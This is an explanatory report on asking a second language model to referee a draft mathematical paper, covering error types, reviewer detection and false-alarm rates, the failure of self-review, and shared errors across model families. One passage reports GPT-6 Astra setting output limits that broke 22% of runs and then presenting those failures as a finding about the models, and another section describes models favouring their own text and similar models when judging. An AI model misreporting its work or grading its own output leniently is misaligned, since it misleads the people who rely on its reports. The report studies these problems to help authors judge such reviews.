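# Using a Second Language Model to Review a Draft Mathematical Paper

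## What does a second model's review of a mathematical draft involve?

A mathematician who has drafted a paper, alone or with the help of a language model such as Claude, GPT or Gemini, can ask another language model to find errors in it. This resembles refereeing, in which a journal asks an outside expert to judge a paper before publication, but the author runs the check, often before anyone else has seen the paper, and decides alone what to do about the result. *AI reviews are the new normal* (Gehrunger, 2026) reports that many mathematicians now do this before they post a paper online.

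Suppose an author has a 30-page draft with one main theorem. The author wrote most of it, but a language model (the author model) supplied the proofs of two lemmas, smaller results that the main proof uses. The author uploads the draft to a model from a different company (the reviewer model) and asks it to referee the paper. The reviewer model returns a report with nine specific objections, or flags. One concerns a step in a lemma, another a missing assumption in the main theorem, and a third a sentence in the introduction. The author has to check all nine, because some will identify real errors and others will be based on a misreading. A report that identifies no serious error is a clean report.

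The request to the second model can be one line or a page long. *ProofCouncil* (2026), which describes a program for attacking open mathematical problems, includes a fairly detailed request for the model to act as a strict referee and check each paragraph for errors, gaps, unproved lemmas, vague wording and assumptions missing where the author applies a known result. The model must also look up cited results on the web and run code as a cross-check where that makes sense. Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, describes a lighter habit of giving a promising argument to two or three other models, asking what is wrong with it, and then reading it critically oneself. Idrissi says the models' agreement doesn't settle whether the argument is correct, but their objections often save time.

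### What can go wrong in a paper

A mathematical paper has several parts, and each can go wrong in its own way. Definitions fix the meaning of the paper's objects. Theorems, propositions, and lemmas state what holds and under which hypotheses, and proofs justify these statements. Citations bring in results from other papers, and exposition motivates and explains the rest.

A definition can fail to define anything, for instance when it refers to the smallest element of a set that might be empty, and a statement can be false. *How to referee a math paper* reports quite a few false theorems in submitted and published papers whose proofs were fine but whose statements didn't match what the authors had in mind. The guide recommends trying examples, which it considers a better way to find such mistakes than reading the proof carefully. Often the statement is missing a hypothesis. For example, a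 theorem stated for every integer *n* may need *n* ≥ 2. Even good referees miss such omissions. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), researchers translated theorems from 50 papers in a leading mathematics journal into a formal language, then had Claude and GPT models audit the translations. In 7 of the 50 papers, the audits found that a published theorem was false without an additional, usually trivial, assumption.

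A step in a proof can be wrong, or it can have a gap. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) defines an error as an incorrect claim or calculation, and a gap as a claim that the argument needs but does not support. In that study, a model auditing chains of machine-written mathematical reasoning rejected 34 of them, 20 for gaps and 14 for errors. Gaps are hard to judge because the missing argument may be one line long or may not exist. A proof can also apply a theorem where its hypotheses do not hold, or carry a wrong constant from one line to the next.

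A cited paper may not contain the result attributed to it, or may not exist. Language models sometimes invent references, and an author who cannot find a cited paper may not be able to tell why. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026), an audit of eight machine-written proofs, describes an unresolved case in which a mismatched initial in a reference could have come from a copying error, a different author in the same research group, or a fabrication.

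Exposition can be unclear or promise too much. Overpromising is more common than one might guess, judging by the best available inventory of errors in research papers. That inventory is a test set of 717 errors in 200 preprints, described in *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026), a technical report on a family of open language models. Most of the errors were drawn from corrections that the authors made in later versions. The set excludes typos and matters of style.

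| Kind of error | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Broken proof step | 210 | A lemma concludes that a sequence of functions converges together with its derivatives; the results it cites give convergence of the functions only |
| Missing or violated hypothesis | 173 | A proof applies an operator to an input that may lie outside the operator's domain |
| Overclaim in the text | 131 | The prose promises faster-than-linear convergence; the analysis proves a linear rate |
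| Theorem stronger than its proof | 93 | The stated error is of order *h*⁴; expanding the formula gives only *h*³ |
| Faulty algorithm | 75 | A simulation lets a quantity go negative that must stay nonnegative |
| Other false assertion | 35 | A formula that holds only in a limit appears as exact at a finite value |

Most of these preprints are in numerical analysis, so a collection of algebra papers would presumably contain fewer faulty algorithms. Still, broken proof steps make up less than a third of the errors. A reviewer who checked only whether each line of a proof follows from the previous one would miss many of the others.

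### Serious and minor errors

A serious error makes a main claim false or leaves it unproved until someone does substantial work. A minor error can be fixed routinely without affecting the main claims. The kind of error does not determine how serious it is. The missing assumptions in the *Annals* papers made theorems false as stated, yet most were trivial to supply. A reversed inequality may be a typo, or the whole argument may depend on it.

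Researchers who build test sets mostly grade an error by the repair it needs, though their scales differ. The K2 Team use three grades. Their "serious" grade covers errors whose full repair would need an essentially new proof or a major loss in what the paper establishes, and errors with no known repair. Only 47 of the 717 errors qualify. The grade doesn't depend on whether the affected result is the main theorem, so an error in a side lemma with no known repair counts as serious, though the paper's author might consider it minor.

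Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, separate fatal errors from recoverable ones in machine-written proofs. They had experts read each proof to the end because such proofs often contain small slips before the fatal error. The same reasoning applies to any review, since a reviewer that stops at the first problem it finds may report a minor notation issue and miss a serious error later on.

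### What human refereeing leaves behind

Mathematicians know that journals don't catch all of this, which leaves a second model something to add. For *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, Greiffenhagen (2024) interviewed 95 people, nearly all of them editors of mathematics journals. They said that referees rarely read a paper line by line. A referee looks for the main structure of the argument, finds the few places where the difficulty must lie, reads those closely, and accepts much of the rest as plausible. Most papers get a single referee, who spends eight to ten hours on average, although some reported fifty. Referees seldom find a mistake that invalidates a result. More often they get stuck at a gap and ask the author to fill it, which the author usually can.

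Sometimes an author cannot answer a referee's question. In 1993, questions from Nick Katz, a referee of Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, exposed a gap that took Wiles and Richard Taylor a year to repair. Fukui (2026), in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, calls this refereeing at its best but notes that the circumstances were exceptional, because the best possible experts were reading the most important result in decades. Ordinary papers get far less attention. Even at theoretical computer science conferences, which publish many proofs, referees rarely check a submission's proofs in full, according to Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*.

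Preprints on arXiv, the server where mathematicians post their work, have not been refereed. The editors Greiffenhagen interviewed mostly trusted refereed papers more, but claimed only that peer review "adds a bit of certainty". They also agreed that the author is primarily responsible for correctness, which is one reason an author might want their own check.

### How to measure a reviewer

Three numbers describe how well a reviewer performs. The detection rate is the share of flawed drafts it catches, the false alarm rate is the share of correct drafts it rejects, and precision is the share of its objections that identify real errors. For a given kind of draft, the first two depend only on the reviewer, but precision also depends on the share of drafts that are flawed.

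For example, a reviewer might have a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 20%. If 10 of 100 drafts contain a serious error, it rejects 8 of those 10 and 18 of the 90 correct drafts, so 8 of its 26 rejections (31%) are deserved. Of the 74 drafts that pass, 2 (2.7%) are flawed. The next case keeps the same reviewer but assumes that half of the drafts are flawed.

| Flawed drafts in 100 | Rejected | Flawed among the rejected | Passed | Flawed among the passed |
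|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26 | 8 (31%) | 74 | 2 (2.7%) |
| 50 | 50 | 40 (80%) | 50 | 10 (20%) |

When a larger share of drafts is flawed, a rejection is much more credible and a pass much less so. If *p* is the share of flawed drafts, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of rejections that are deserved is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*). An author with a well-tested proof should therefore trust a rejection less, and a pass more, than an author who has just pasted in a machine-written argument.

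Gehrunger's figures from a search for counterexamples in 656 arXiv papers from before August 2026 help show which row is more realistic. About 6% of the papers had an error that required reworking a central claim, and about 30% had one that was simple to fix. Since such a search can miss errors, the true rate of serious errors is probably higher than 6%. With a rate of 6%, the formula implies that only about one rejection in five would be deserved. The share of flawed drafts can be far higher for machine-written proofs of hard problems.

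The 80% and 20% are round but realistic numbers. Kong and colleagues tested models on 888 machine-written proofs at the level of undergraduate and doctoral examinations. GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting rejected 73% of the invalid proofs and 21% of the valid ones. Claude Opus 4.8 was far more lenient, rejecting 38% of the invalid proofs and under 4% of the valid ones. If 10 of 100 drafts were flawed, a reviewer with Claude's rates would reject about seven drafts. More than half of those rejections would be correct, but the reviewer would miss about six flawed drafts. Both models now have successors, but lowering the false alarm rate can still lower the detection rate.

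Detection rates can include cases where the reviewer rejects a flawed proof for the wrong reason. When Kong and colleagues also required the model's explanation to agree with the experts about what was wrong, GPT-5.5's score fell from 73% to 55%. The lower figure matters more to an author, since a correct verdict with the wrong explanation leads them to repair a sound step.

The figures so far count drafts. For an author with one draft, low precision means many flags to check, and the number can grow quickly. Jayaram and colleagues give the example of a model that raises ten possible issues per run and has a 10% chance of including the critical one. Over ten runs, the author must check about a hundred flags to find one that matters.

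The time needed to check a model's flags depends on how concrete they are. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) observes that when a flag names a case in which a lemma fails, such as *n* = 2, and gives the reason, checking it takes minutes, while checking all the proofs in a paper might take weeks. A report with no flags offers nothing comparable to check. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes a similar procedure for economic theory, notes that a claim is not certified just because a verifier fails to break it.

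Papers use different, and sometimes opposite, names for these quantities. Kong and colleagues treat a valid proof as the "positive" case, so their true negative rate is what this report calls the detection rate. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, calls the acceptance of a flawed proof a false negative, while *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of automatic graders, calls the acceptance of a wrong answer a false positive. The K2 Team report "issue recovery", a detection rate counted over individual errors instead of whole drafts. Comparing two published figures therefore requires knowing what each paper counts as a positive.

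### Four arrangements

"Asking a model to check the paper" can mean several different things, depending on what the reviewer model is and what it sees.

The easiest way to get a review is to type "now check this for errors" into the conversation in which the model wrote the lemmas. Everything in that conversation remains in the model's input, including its abandoned attempts, its arguments for the proof and any approval from the author.

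In a fresh session, the author opens a new conversation with the same model and pastes in only the draft, so the model doesn't see the earlier conversation. The program in *ProofCouncil* can instead use a critic that keeps its history from round to round. When that critic accepts a proof, the program calls a fresh critic for an additional audit and withholds the author model's working notes, which fresh critics in the main loop do receive.

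Switching to a model from another family brings in different training as well as a new conversation. A family here means the models from one developer that share much of their training, so GPT and Claude are different families, while a newer GPT model belongs to the same family as an older one.

A review pipeline is a program that makes many model calls in fixed roles and merges the results into one review. The tool that Jayaram and colleagues built at Google divides a paper into segments and has separate calls examine each segment with the full paper as context. A last call removes duplicates and uses web search to check for invented papers and theorems. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses a final call to decide which of the errors flagged in individual lemmas and theorems are genuine. The calls can use one model family or several, so a pipeline may be more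 thorough than a single call but no more independent of the author model.

These labels apply to passages more than to papers. In the 30-page draft, a model wrote two of the lemmas, and for those the reviewer from another company is a model of another family. The author wrote the rest, so no model is checking its own work there. Once the author accepts a repair from the reviewer, the reviewer becomes the author model for the repaired passage and would be checking its own work if it reviewed that passage again.

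## Why is a model a poor judge of its own draft?

Asking the author model to check its own draft is easy, but the verdict is often wrong. Experiments suggest three separate causes. A model often can't tell that its reasoning is wrong from the reasoning alone. It also corrects an error less often in its own output than when a user presents the same error. And it may rate its own text above other text that is just as good. Opening a new conversation helps with only some of these problems.

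### Reasoning that looks right to the model that produced it

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that language models got fewer answers right on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, after reviewing their own work. Many researchers at the time thought that a model could improve its answers by criticising them, and the paper tested this on sets of questions where earlier papers had reported gains. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems, then answered again using that review. On 200 GSM8K questions, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5 fell from 75.9% to 74.7%, and Meta's Llama 2 fell from 62.0% to 36.5%.

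The earlier gains returned only when the procedure used the true answers to stop the review as soon as the model was right. GPT-4's score then rose to 97.5%. An author with a doubtful lemma has no answer key, so the results without one are the relevant ones. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three quarters of the time, and when it changed an answer, it replaced a right answer with a wrong one more often than it corrected a mistake. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

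How far the score fell depended on the request. GPT-4 Turbo's score fell from 91.5% to 88.0% in the first round when it was asked to report any serious problems, but only to 91.0% when it was asked neutrally to verify the answer and explain. A request to find problems suggests that there are some, so a model may report problems even in a correct answer. *Are You Sure?* (2023) found a similar drop in performance when a user challenged the model's answer. The safest reading is that self-review did not help the stronger models of 2023, and that a leading request made it harmful.

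A model can be a poor judge of its own work even outside the conversation that produced it. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) sent each of GPT-4's solutions back to GPT-4 as a separate query, which amounts to a fresh session, and it still checked them poorly. They used puzzles whose solutions a short program can check exactly. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers to make 24. In graph colouring, the solver colours the points of a network so that no two joined points match. Blocksworld asks for a sequence of moves that rearranges stacked blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with its vocabulary disguised. When GPT-4 rejected a solution, its criticism went into the next attempt, for up to 15 rounds.

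| Puzzle | Solved in one attempt | Solved with GPT-4 as its own checker | Solved with an exact program as checker | Wrong solutions GPT-4 rejected | Correct solutions GPT-4 rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 90% | 21% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 93% | 96% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 81% | 15% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 99% | 97% |

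The program in the fourth column told GPT-4 only whether a solution was right or wrong. The last two columns give the detection rate and the false alarm rate, which need to be read together. In graph colouring, GPT-4 detected 93% of the wrong colourings, but it rejected nearly all the correct ones too. It accepted 25 of 382 wrong colourings (7%) and 5 of 118 correct ones (4%), so the colourings it accepted were, if anything, slightly more likely to be wrong than those it rejected. Its criticisms were no more reliable. It cited connections that the network didn't have and often missed the one pair of points that really clashed.

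This is surprising because checking a colouring is far easier than finding one: you only have to compare the two colours at the ends of each connection. Much of the optimism about self-review rested on this difference in difficulty, which does exist for a program that carries out the check. Stechly and colleagues doubted that it helps a language model, which may not be carrying out the check. In the Game of 24, for example, GPT-4 sometimes evaluated an expression to 24 and still marked it wrong.

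Both papers tested models that answered more or less directly. Developers have since trained reasoning models, which write out a long stretch of working before they answer and often change course partway through. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) counted words that tend to mark a change of direction, such as "wait" and "however", in collections of training examples. The typical example contained none in the older kind of collection, but 30 and 170 in two large collections drawn from the output of reasoning models. Models trained this way do correct themselves while they work, so the title of the 2023 paper is not a good description of current systems. GPT-5.5's false alarm rate of 21% on examination-level proofs, given earlier, is also far below 96%.

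A reasoning model has already done some checking by the time it finishes a proof. A second look by the same model is therefore less promising than it sounds, because the errors still in the draft are the ones it missed the first time. Recent models do leave such errors. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has been testing models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. Astra set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. This is a single case from outside mathematics, but the pattern is familiar from proofs. An early step is wrong, every later step is consistent with it, and rereading the later steps doesn't reveal the mistake.

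### The same error on the other side of the conversation

A model may fail to correct its own mistake because it lacks the necessary knowledge or because it doesn't use the knowledge it has. Tsui designed an experiment to distinguish these causes. In one condition, the user asks a question, the experimenter plants a wrong answer in the model's reply, and the model continues from there. In the other, the user's message contains both the same question and the same wrong answer, and the model replies. The two conditions use the same words and differ only in the markers that identify who is speaking.

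Tsui measured how often the model reached the right answer when the error was in its own turn (*A*ₒ) and when the error was in the user's message (*A*ᵤ). The blind spot is 1 − *A*ₒ/*A*ᵤ. A model that recovers from 60% of errors in the user's message but only 21% of those in its own turn has a blind spot of 65%. A blind spot of zero means that the position of the error makes no difference.

The test set had 286 trivial questions with an obvious wrong answer, 1,313 word problems with an error inserted into a worked solution, and 448 harder problems with errors that language models had made. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without extended reasoning. It was large even on the trivial questions, where a lack of knowledge is an unlikely explanation. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the few commercial models whose replies an experimenter could begin this way, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

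Small changes removed most of the blind spot. Adding the word "Wait" after the planted error cut it by 89.3% on average. Further training of one small Llama model on 5,306 examples of reasoning, many of which contained self-corrections, cut it by 76%, though almost none of those examples were mathematical. Reasoning models showed a small blind spot or a negative one, meaning that they corrected their own errors slightly more often than the user's. The clearest comparison comes from Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which can run with or without extended reasoning. The 32-billion-parameter version reached the right answer in 4.5% of cases without it and 89.4% with it. The blind spot therefore depends on how the model is run as well as on the model itself, and an author who turns off extended reasoning to save time may bring it back.

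Tsui also looked inside two small models for the cause. He compared the model's internal state in the two conditions for each planted error, then averaged the differences to get a direction that seems to encode whose turn it is. Pushing the model's state along this direction, towards "the user wrote this", made it correct its own errors more often, and a stronger push generally had a larger effect. A random push of the same size mostly did little. Tsui cautions that the direction tracks the speaker's role in the conversation, and that the experiment can't show whether a model recognises its own authorship.

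It is less clear how much of this applies to a request for review. In the experiment, the model continued after the error without being asked to check anything. A direct request to look for mistakes might have some of the same effect as "Wait". Most of the planted errors also weren't the tested model's own. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and moved them into the user's message, the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. The models had the knowledge to catch these errors but had missed them in their own output. Tsui treats the figure as a lower bound on the problem, since the remaining errors might have a mixture of causes. Because around nine in ten errors still went uncaught, presenting a model's draft as the user's may be only a limited remedy for an author.

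### Preferring familiar text

A reviewer also has to judge whether a passage is good enough, and a model may favour its own work even when it has found no error to excuse. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), language models scored summaries of news articles and gave their own higher scores than others that human judges considered equally good. When the researchers trained models to recognise their own text more reliably, the preference grew along with that ability.

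Those results came from older models on a task with no right answer, and a preference between equally good summaries does little harm. But if a model preferred its own version to a better one, an author who relied on its judgement could discard an improvement. Recent models' work still leaves room for improvement. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

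Panickssery and colleagues didn't test proofs. A proof's validity doesn't depend on its style, so the preference may matter less there than in an introduction or an explanation of the main idea. It could still matter where a proof skips a step. A reader is less likely to ask for the missing argument when a phrase like "by a standard compactness argument" sounds natural, and a model's own phrases presumably sound natural to it. Someone could test this guess by asking a model to review the same flawed proof in its own wording and in a mathematician's.

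### What changes in a fresh session

A fresh session removes the earlier conversation, so the model has no previous position to stay consistent with. The draft also arrives in the user's message, a change that helped in Tsui's experiment. But the model has the same training as before. If it learned a false version of a theorem, that error remains in the new session, and any preference for its own style can affect its review of the pasted text just as much.

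The most direct evidence on proofs is an informal test, *Proof Left as an Exercise for the Reader*, from a blog on AI and mathematics. The blogger gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the 12 problems from two school competitions, the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad and the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, and told it to end with a set sentence if it had not found a complete proof. The blogger then gave each solution without that sentence to Gemini in a fresh session and asked whether the proof was largely complete or had significant gaps. The blogger repeated the procedure with OpenAI's o3-mini-high on the same problems, then with Gemini on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition.

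| Model and problems | Flawed proofs | Admitted in the same answer | Caught in a fresh session | Missed both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, school olympiads | 9 of 12 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| o3-mini-high, school olympiads | 11 of 12 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Putnam | 5 of 12 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The fresh session helped Gemini a lot but barely helped o3-mini-high. Neither model rejected a correct proof. The numbers are small, and the blogger graded the proofs alone and suspected that as many as three bad Putnam proofs had gone undetected instead of one. The two checks also differed in form as well as session, since the first was a note at the end of a long answer and the second was a direct question about a finished proof. A clean comparison would give the same model the same request about the same proof, once in the original conversation and once in a new one. None of the experiments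 described here did that, so the size of the benefit from the fresh session alone remains uncertain.

Some errors survived review in a fresh session. On one olympiad problem, about a snail called Turbo, the fresh session identified the gap in the proof but judged that it wasn't critical. The blogger wondered whether it was lenient because the final answer was right. Another error survived on the first Putnam problem, which asks for which positive integers *n* the equation 2*a*ⁿ + 3*b*ⁿ = 4*c*ⁿ has a solution in positive integers. For *n* ≥ 3, an argument about even numbers shows that *a*, *b* and *c* must all be even, which is impossible once common factors have been cancelled. For *n* = 2, this argument fails because *c* can be odd, and a proof has to use divisibility by 3. o3-mini-high applied the even-number argument to every *n* ≥ 2. When asked to grade this solution in a fresh chat,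 it gave full marks all four times. It had no earlier conversation to defend, so it had evidently made the same mistake in grading the proof as in writing it.

An even clearer example is a theorem that Gemini apparently invented, an error that web search exposed but a new conversation did not. The blogger also tried Gemini on six unsolved problems of Paul Erdős, and one supposed proof passed both checks. It depended entirely on a cited result that directly implied the conjecture. The result was probably fictitious, and it was not the theorem with that number in the cited textbook. In another fresh session, the blogger asked Gemini whether the result was correct. Its answer was yes without web search and no with it.

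A fresh session can also lose useful information. On one Putnam problem, Gemini replaced a sum with an integral and got the right final answer. The blogger could read its working, which ended with a remark that seemed to acknowledge that the argument wasn't fully rigorous. The polished solution omitted the remark, and the fresh session accepted the proof. With the working, the fresh session would have had that remark, but also the model's arguments for the proof, which is presumably why the program in *ProofCouncil* withholds the author model's notes from its final audit. A simple compromise is to ask the author model, before leaving the conversation, which steps it was least sure of, and then check those by hand.

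### When checking its own work helps

Even so, a model's review of its own work can be useful. Gemini correctly proved 3 of the 12 olympiad problems. Five of its proofs passed both checks, including all 3 correct ones, which raised the share of correct proofs from a quarter to three fifths. In Blocksworld, the one puzzle where GPT-4 improved by checking itself, it accepted 85% of the correct plans and 19% of the wrong ones. It was an unreliable checker, but its approval was evidence that a plan was correct, and a new attempt after a rejection had a fair chance of success, neither of which was true on graph colouring.

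Some of the gains that people credit to self-criticism come from the extra attempts a model gets when it writes, criticises and rewrites. Huang and colleagues had three copies of GPT-3.5 debate one another's answers to the GSM8K problems over two rounds, which took nine responses and got 83.0% right. Taking the most common of nine independent answers got 88.2%. Stechly and colleagues used the exact program to check GPT-4's answers to graph-colouring problems. Asking GPT-4 the same question up to 15 times without criticism solved 40% of the problems, slightly more than it solved with detailed feedback. Showing that criticism helps therefore requires a comparison with the same number of attempts made without it.

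Separate instances of GPT-5, some writing proofs and others checking them, solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. They also settled about a third of 66 conjectures in number theory. This is good evidence that a model can work productively with another instance of itself as the critic. But none of these successes depended on GPT-5's judgment of its own proofs, because the proof assistant Lean verified the final versions and a person checked that the formal statements matched the original problems.

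## How independent is one model from another?

An author who distrusts a model's opinion of its own proof can send the draft to a model from another family. How much that helps depends on whether the two models tend to make the same mistakes. Two reviewers are independent if the second is no more likely than usual to miss an error that the first missed. Suppose a GPT model and a Claude model each miss 40% of serious errors. If they are independent, Claude also misses 40% of the serious errors that GPT missed, so 16% of serious errors are missed by both.

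Real reviewers usually do worse than this. If their miss rates are *m*₁ and *m*₂, and *r* is the correlation between their misses, then

P(both miss) = *m*₁*m*₂ + *r*√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁) *m*₂(1 − *m*₂)).

The correlation between two reviewers' misses is 0 if the reviewers are independent and 1 if they miss exactly the same errors. If GPT and Claude each miss 40% of errors, a correlation of 0.5 raises the joint miss rate from 16% to 28%. Claude would then miss 70% of the errors that GPT missed. Similar reasoning applies when GPT wrote the proof, because GPT has already missed any error in the finished draft once.

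### Why different models share mistakes

Competing developers train on much of the same public text, including the same papers, textbooks and lecture notes. If a popular source states a lemma without a hypothesis it needs, several models may learn the false version. Developers also use similar training methods. Models learn from one another's output too, either because a developer trains one model on another's answers or because so much web text is now machine-written. Some errors are also hard for every reader to notice. The authors and referees had already overlooked the missing assumptions in the *Annals* papers.

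Nobody has established how much each cause contributes to the errors models share. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models share errors even with a different kind of automatic judge, but its data could not separate shared training from other explanations, such as an overly literal reading of the instructions.

The difficulty of the questions seems to explain only a small part of why models make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their majority vote was right 72% of the time, while independent models with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Kohli measured each item's difficulty by how much 100 human annotators disagreed about it, and this explained only 7% to 14% of the gap. However,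 an item that people find easy can still be hard for models, so the measure may understate the role of difficulty.

### Stronger models tend to err more alike

Measuring shared error takes care because accurate models often agree simply by being right. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, therefore looked only at questions that both models got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer.

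Kim and colleagues compared the published answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a leaderboard run at Stanford, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on Helm and 42% on Hugging Face. Random guesses among the wrong options would have matched 33% and 13% of the time. Pairs from the same company agreed more often, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to more than 99% of the questions that both missed, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two models.

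This method reveals whether two models make the same mistake once both have gone wrong. It doesn't reveal how often they go wrong on the same questions, which matters more for review. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that covers both:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. For two models that are right 80% of the time on questions with ten options, it is 0.8² + 0.2²/9, or about 64%. If they actually agree on 75% of the questions, κ is about 0.30. The full version of κ also accounts for the probability each model gives each option.

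Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same band. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. The effect was only slightly larger on harder questions, so difficulty alone probably doesn't account for it.

In a related test, nine models marked written answers from other models without an answer key and gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the smaller Qwen model got 41% right on the multiple-choice version and the Llama model got 51%. The self-preference described earlier therefore seems to extend, in a weaker form, to other models that make similar mistakes.

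Recent models show the same pattern. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on picking the better of two answers in 400 cases with a known solution. The models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. The errors of five small open models had a correlation of only 0.20, but those models were right just 66% of the time.

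That extra independence does not make up for using a weaker reviewer. When Hossain and colleagues pooled six strong models with the five small ones, the majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% that GPT, Claude and Grok reached by themselves.

Whether two models share a developer is also a poor guide to their independence. In the same study, errors correlated at 0.42 between strong models from different companies and at 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that the errors of a large Qwen model matched those of Google's Gemma more closely (0.78, on a scale that corrects for chance) than those of a smaller Qwen model (0.52). Similar ability may make two models err alike even when their developers differ.

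### Shared misses on proofs

None of those tests involved checking a proof. The best evidence on proofs comes from *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026), in which three open models graded 1,000 proofs of olympiad problems that experts had also graded. The experts failed 659 of the proofs. Grayzel's figures imply that DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed 63 of these, GPT-OSS-120B passed 120, and both passed the same 46. If their errors had been independent, both would have passed about 11. The correlation in the formula above is about 0.46.

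DeepSeek caught 90% of the flawed proofs overall, but only 74 (62%) of the 120 that GPT-OSS had wrongly passed. That still made it well worth having as a second reviewer, but an author who relied on the 90% figure would have greatly overestimated how many of these it would catch.

Unlike reviewers of a new theorem, the graders in Grayzel's test saw a correct solution to each problem. Grading is much harder without one. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that no model's agreement with experts exceeded 0.53 without a solution or marking scheme, compared with 0.76 between two experts.

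Grayzel's graders also had to choose between marks of 0, 1, 6 and 7 out of 7, with 6 as the pass mark. Experts gave a 4 or 5 to 32 of the 45 flawed proofs that all three models passed. The coarse scale may therefore have inflated the correlation. But a nearly complete proof with one gap is typical of what an author brings to a reviewer.

### Twelve rounds of review

Correlated errors are most misleading when an author repeats the review many times. One draft, about a number attached to elliptic curves called the Manin constant, passed twelve rounds of AI review. If each round had an independent 30% chance of catching a given error, the error would survive all twelve with probability 0.7¹², or about 1.4%, and twelve clean reports would be strong evidence against such an error.

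Suppose instead that half of all errors are invisible to every model used, and that each round has a 60% chance of catching each of the others. One round still catches 30% of errors on average, so the author could not tell the two situations apart from a single review.

| Rounds | Errors missed if every round is independent | Errors missed if half are invisible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 49% | 58% |
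| 3 | 34% | 53% |
| 6 | 12% | 50.2% |
| 12 | 1.4% | 50.0% |

The miss rate in the last column stays at 50% or higher, however many rounds the author runs. Almost all the benefit comes in the first three rounds, and later clean reports add little to what the author already knew.

The correlation between any two rounds in this example is 0.43, close to the value from Grayzel's proofs. Errors that are hard to spot can produce the same correlation as invisible ones, so this doesn't mean that half of real errors are invisible. The difference may not matter much to an author, because an error with a 2% chance of detection per round would survive twelve rounds 78% of the time.

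There is some direct evidence that asking the same model again eventually stops helping. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) collected 64 verdicts from GPT-OSS-120B on each of a set of proofs of Putnam problems. They measured the share of invalid proofs a vote could reject while rejecting at most 5% of the valid ones. That share rose with the number of verdicts and then levelled off, and in their main comparison voting rejected only 38% of the invalid proofs.

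A model that misses an error under one request may find it under another. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) searched for differently worded requests that would lead GPT-OSS-120B to the known errors in 140 flawed proofs. Twelve requests together found nearly all of them, including many that the model missed under an ordinary request, while the strictest one alone found 108. The requests had been tuned on these very proofs, and some of them rejected more than a third of correct proofs, so an author shouldn't expect the same success on a new draft. Still, asking a different question in each round may find more errors than asking the same one twelve times.

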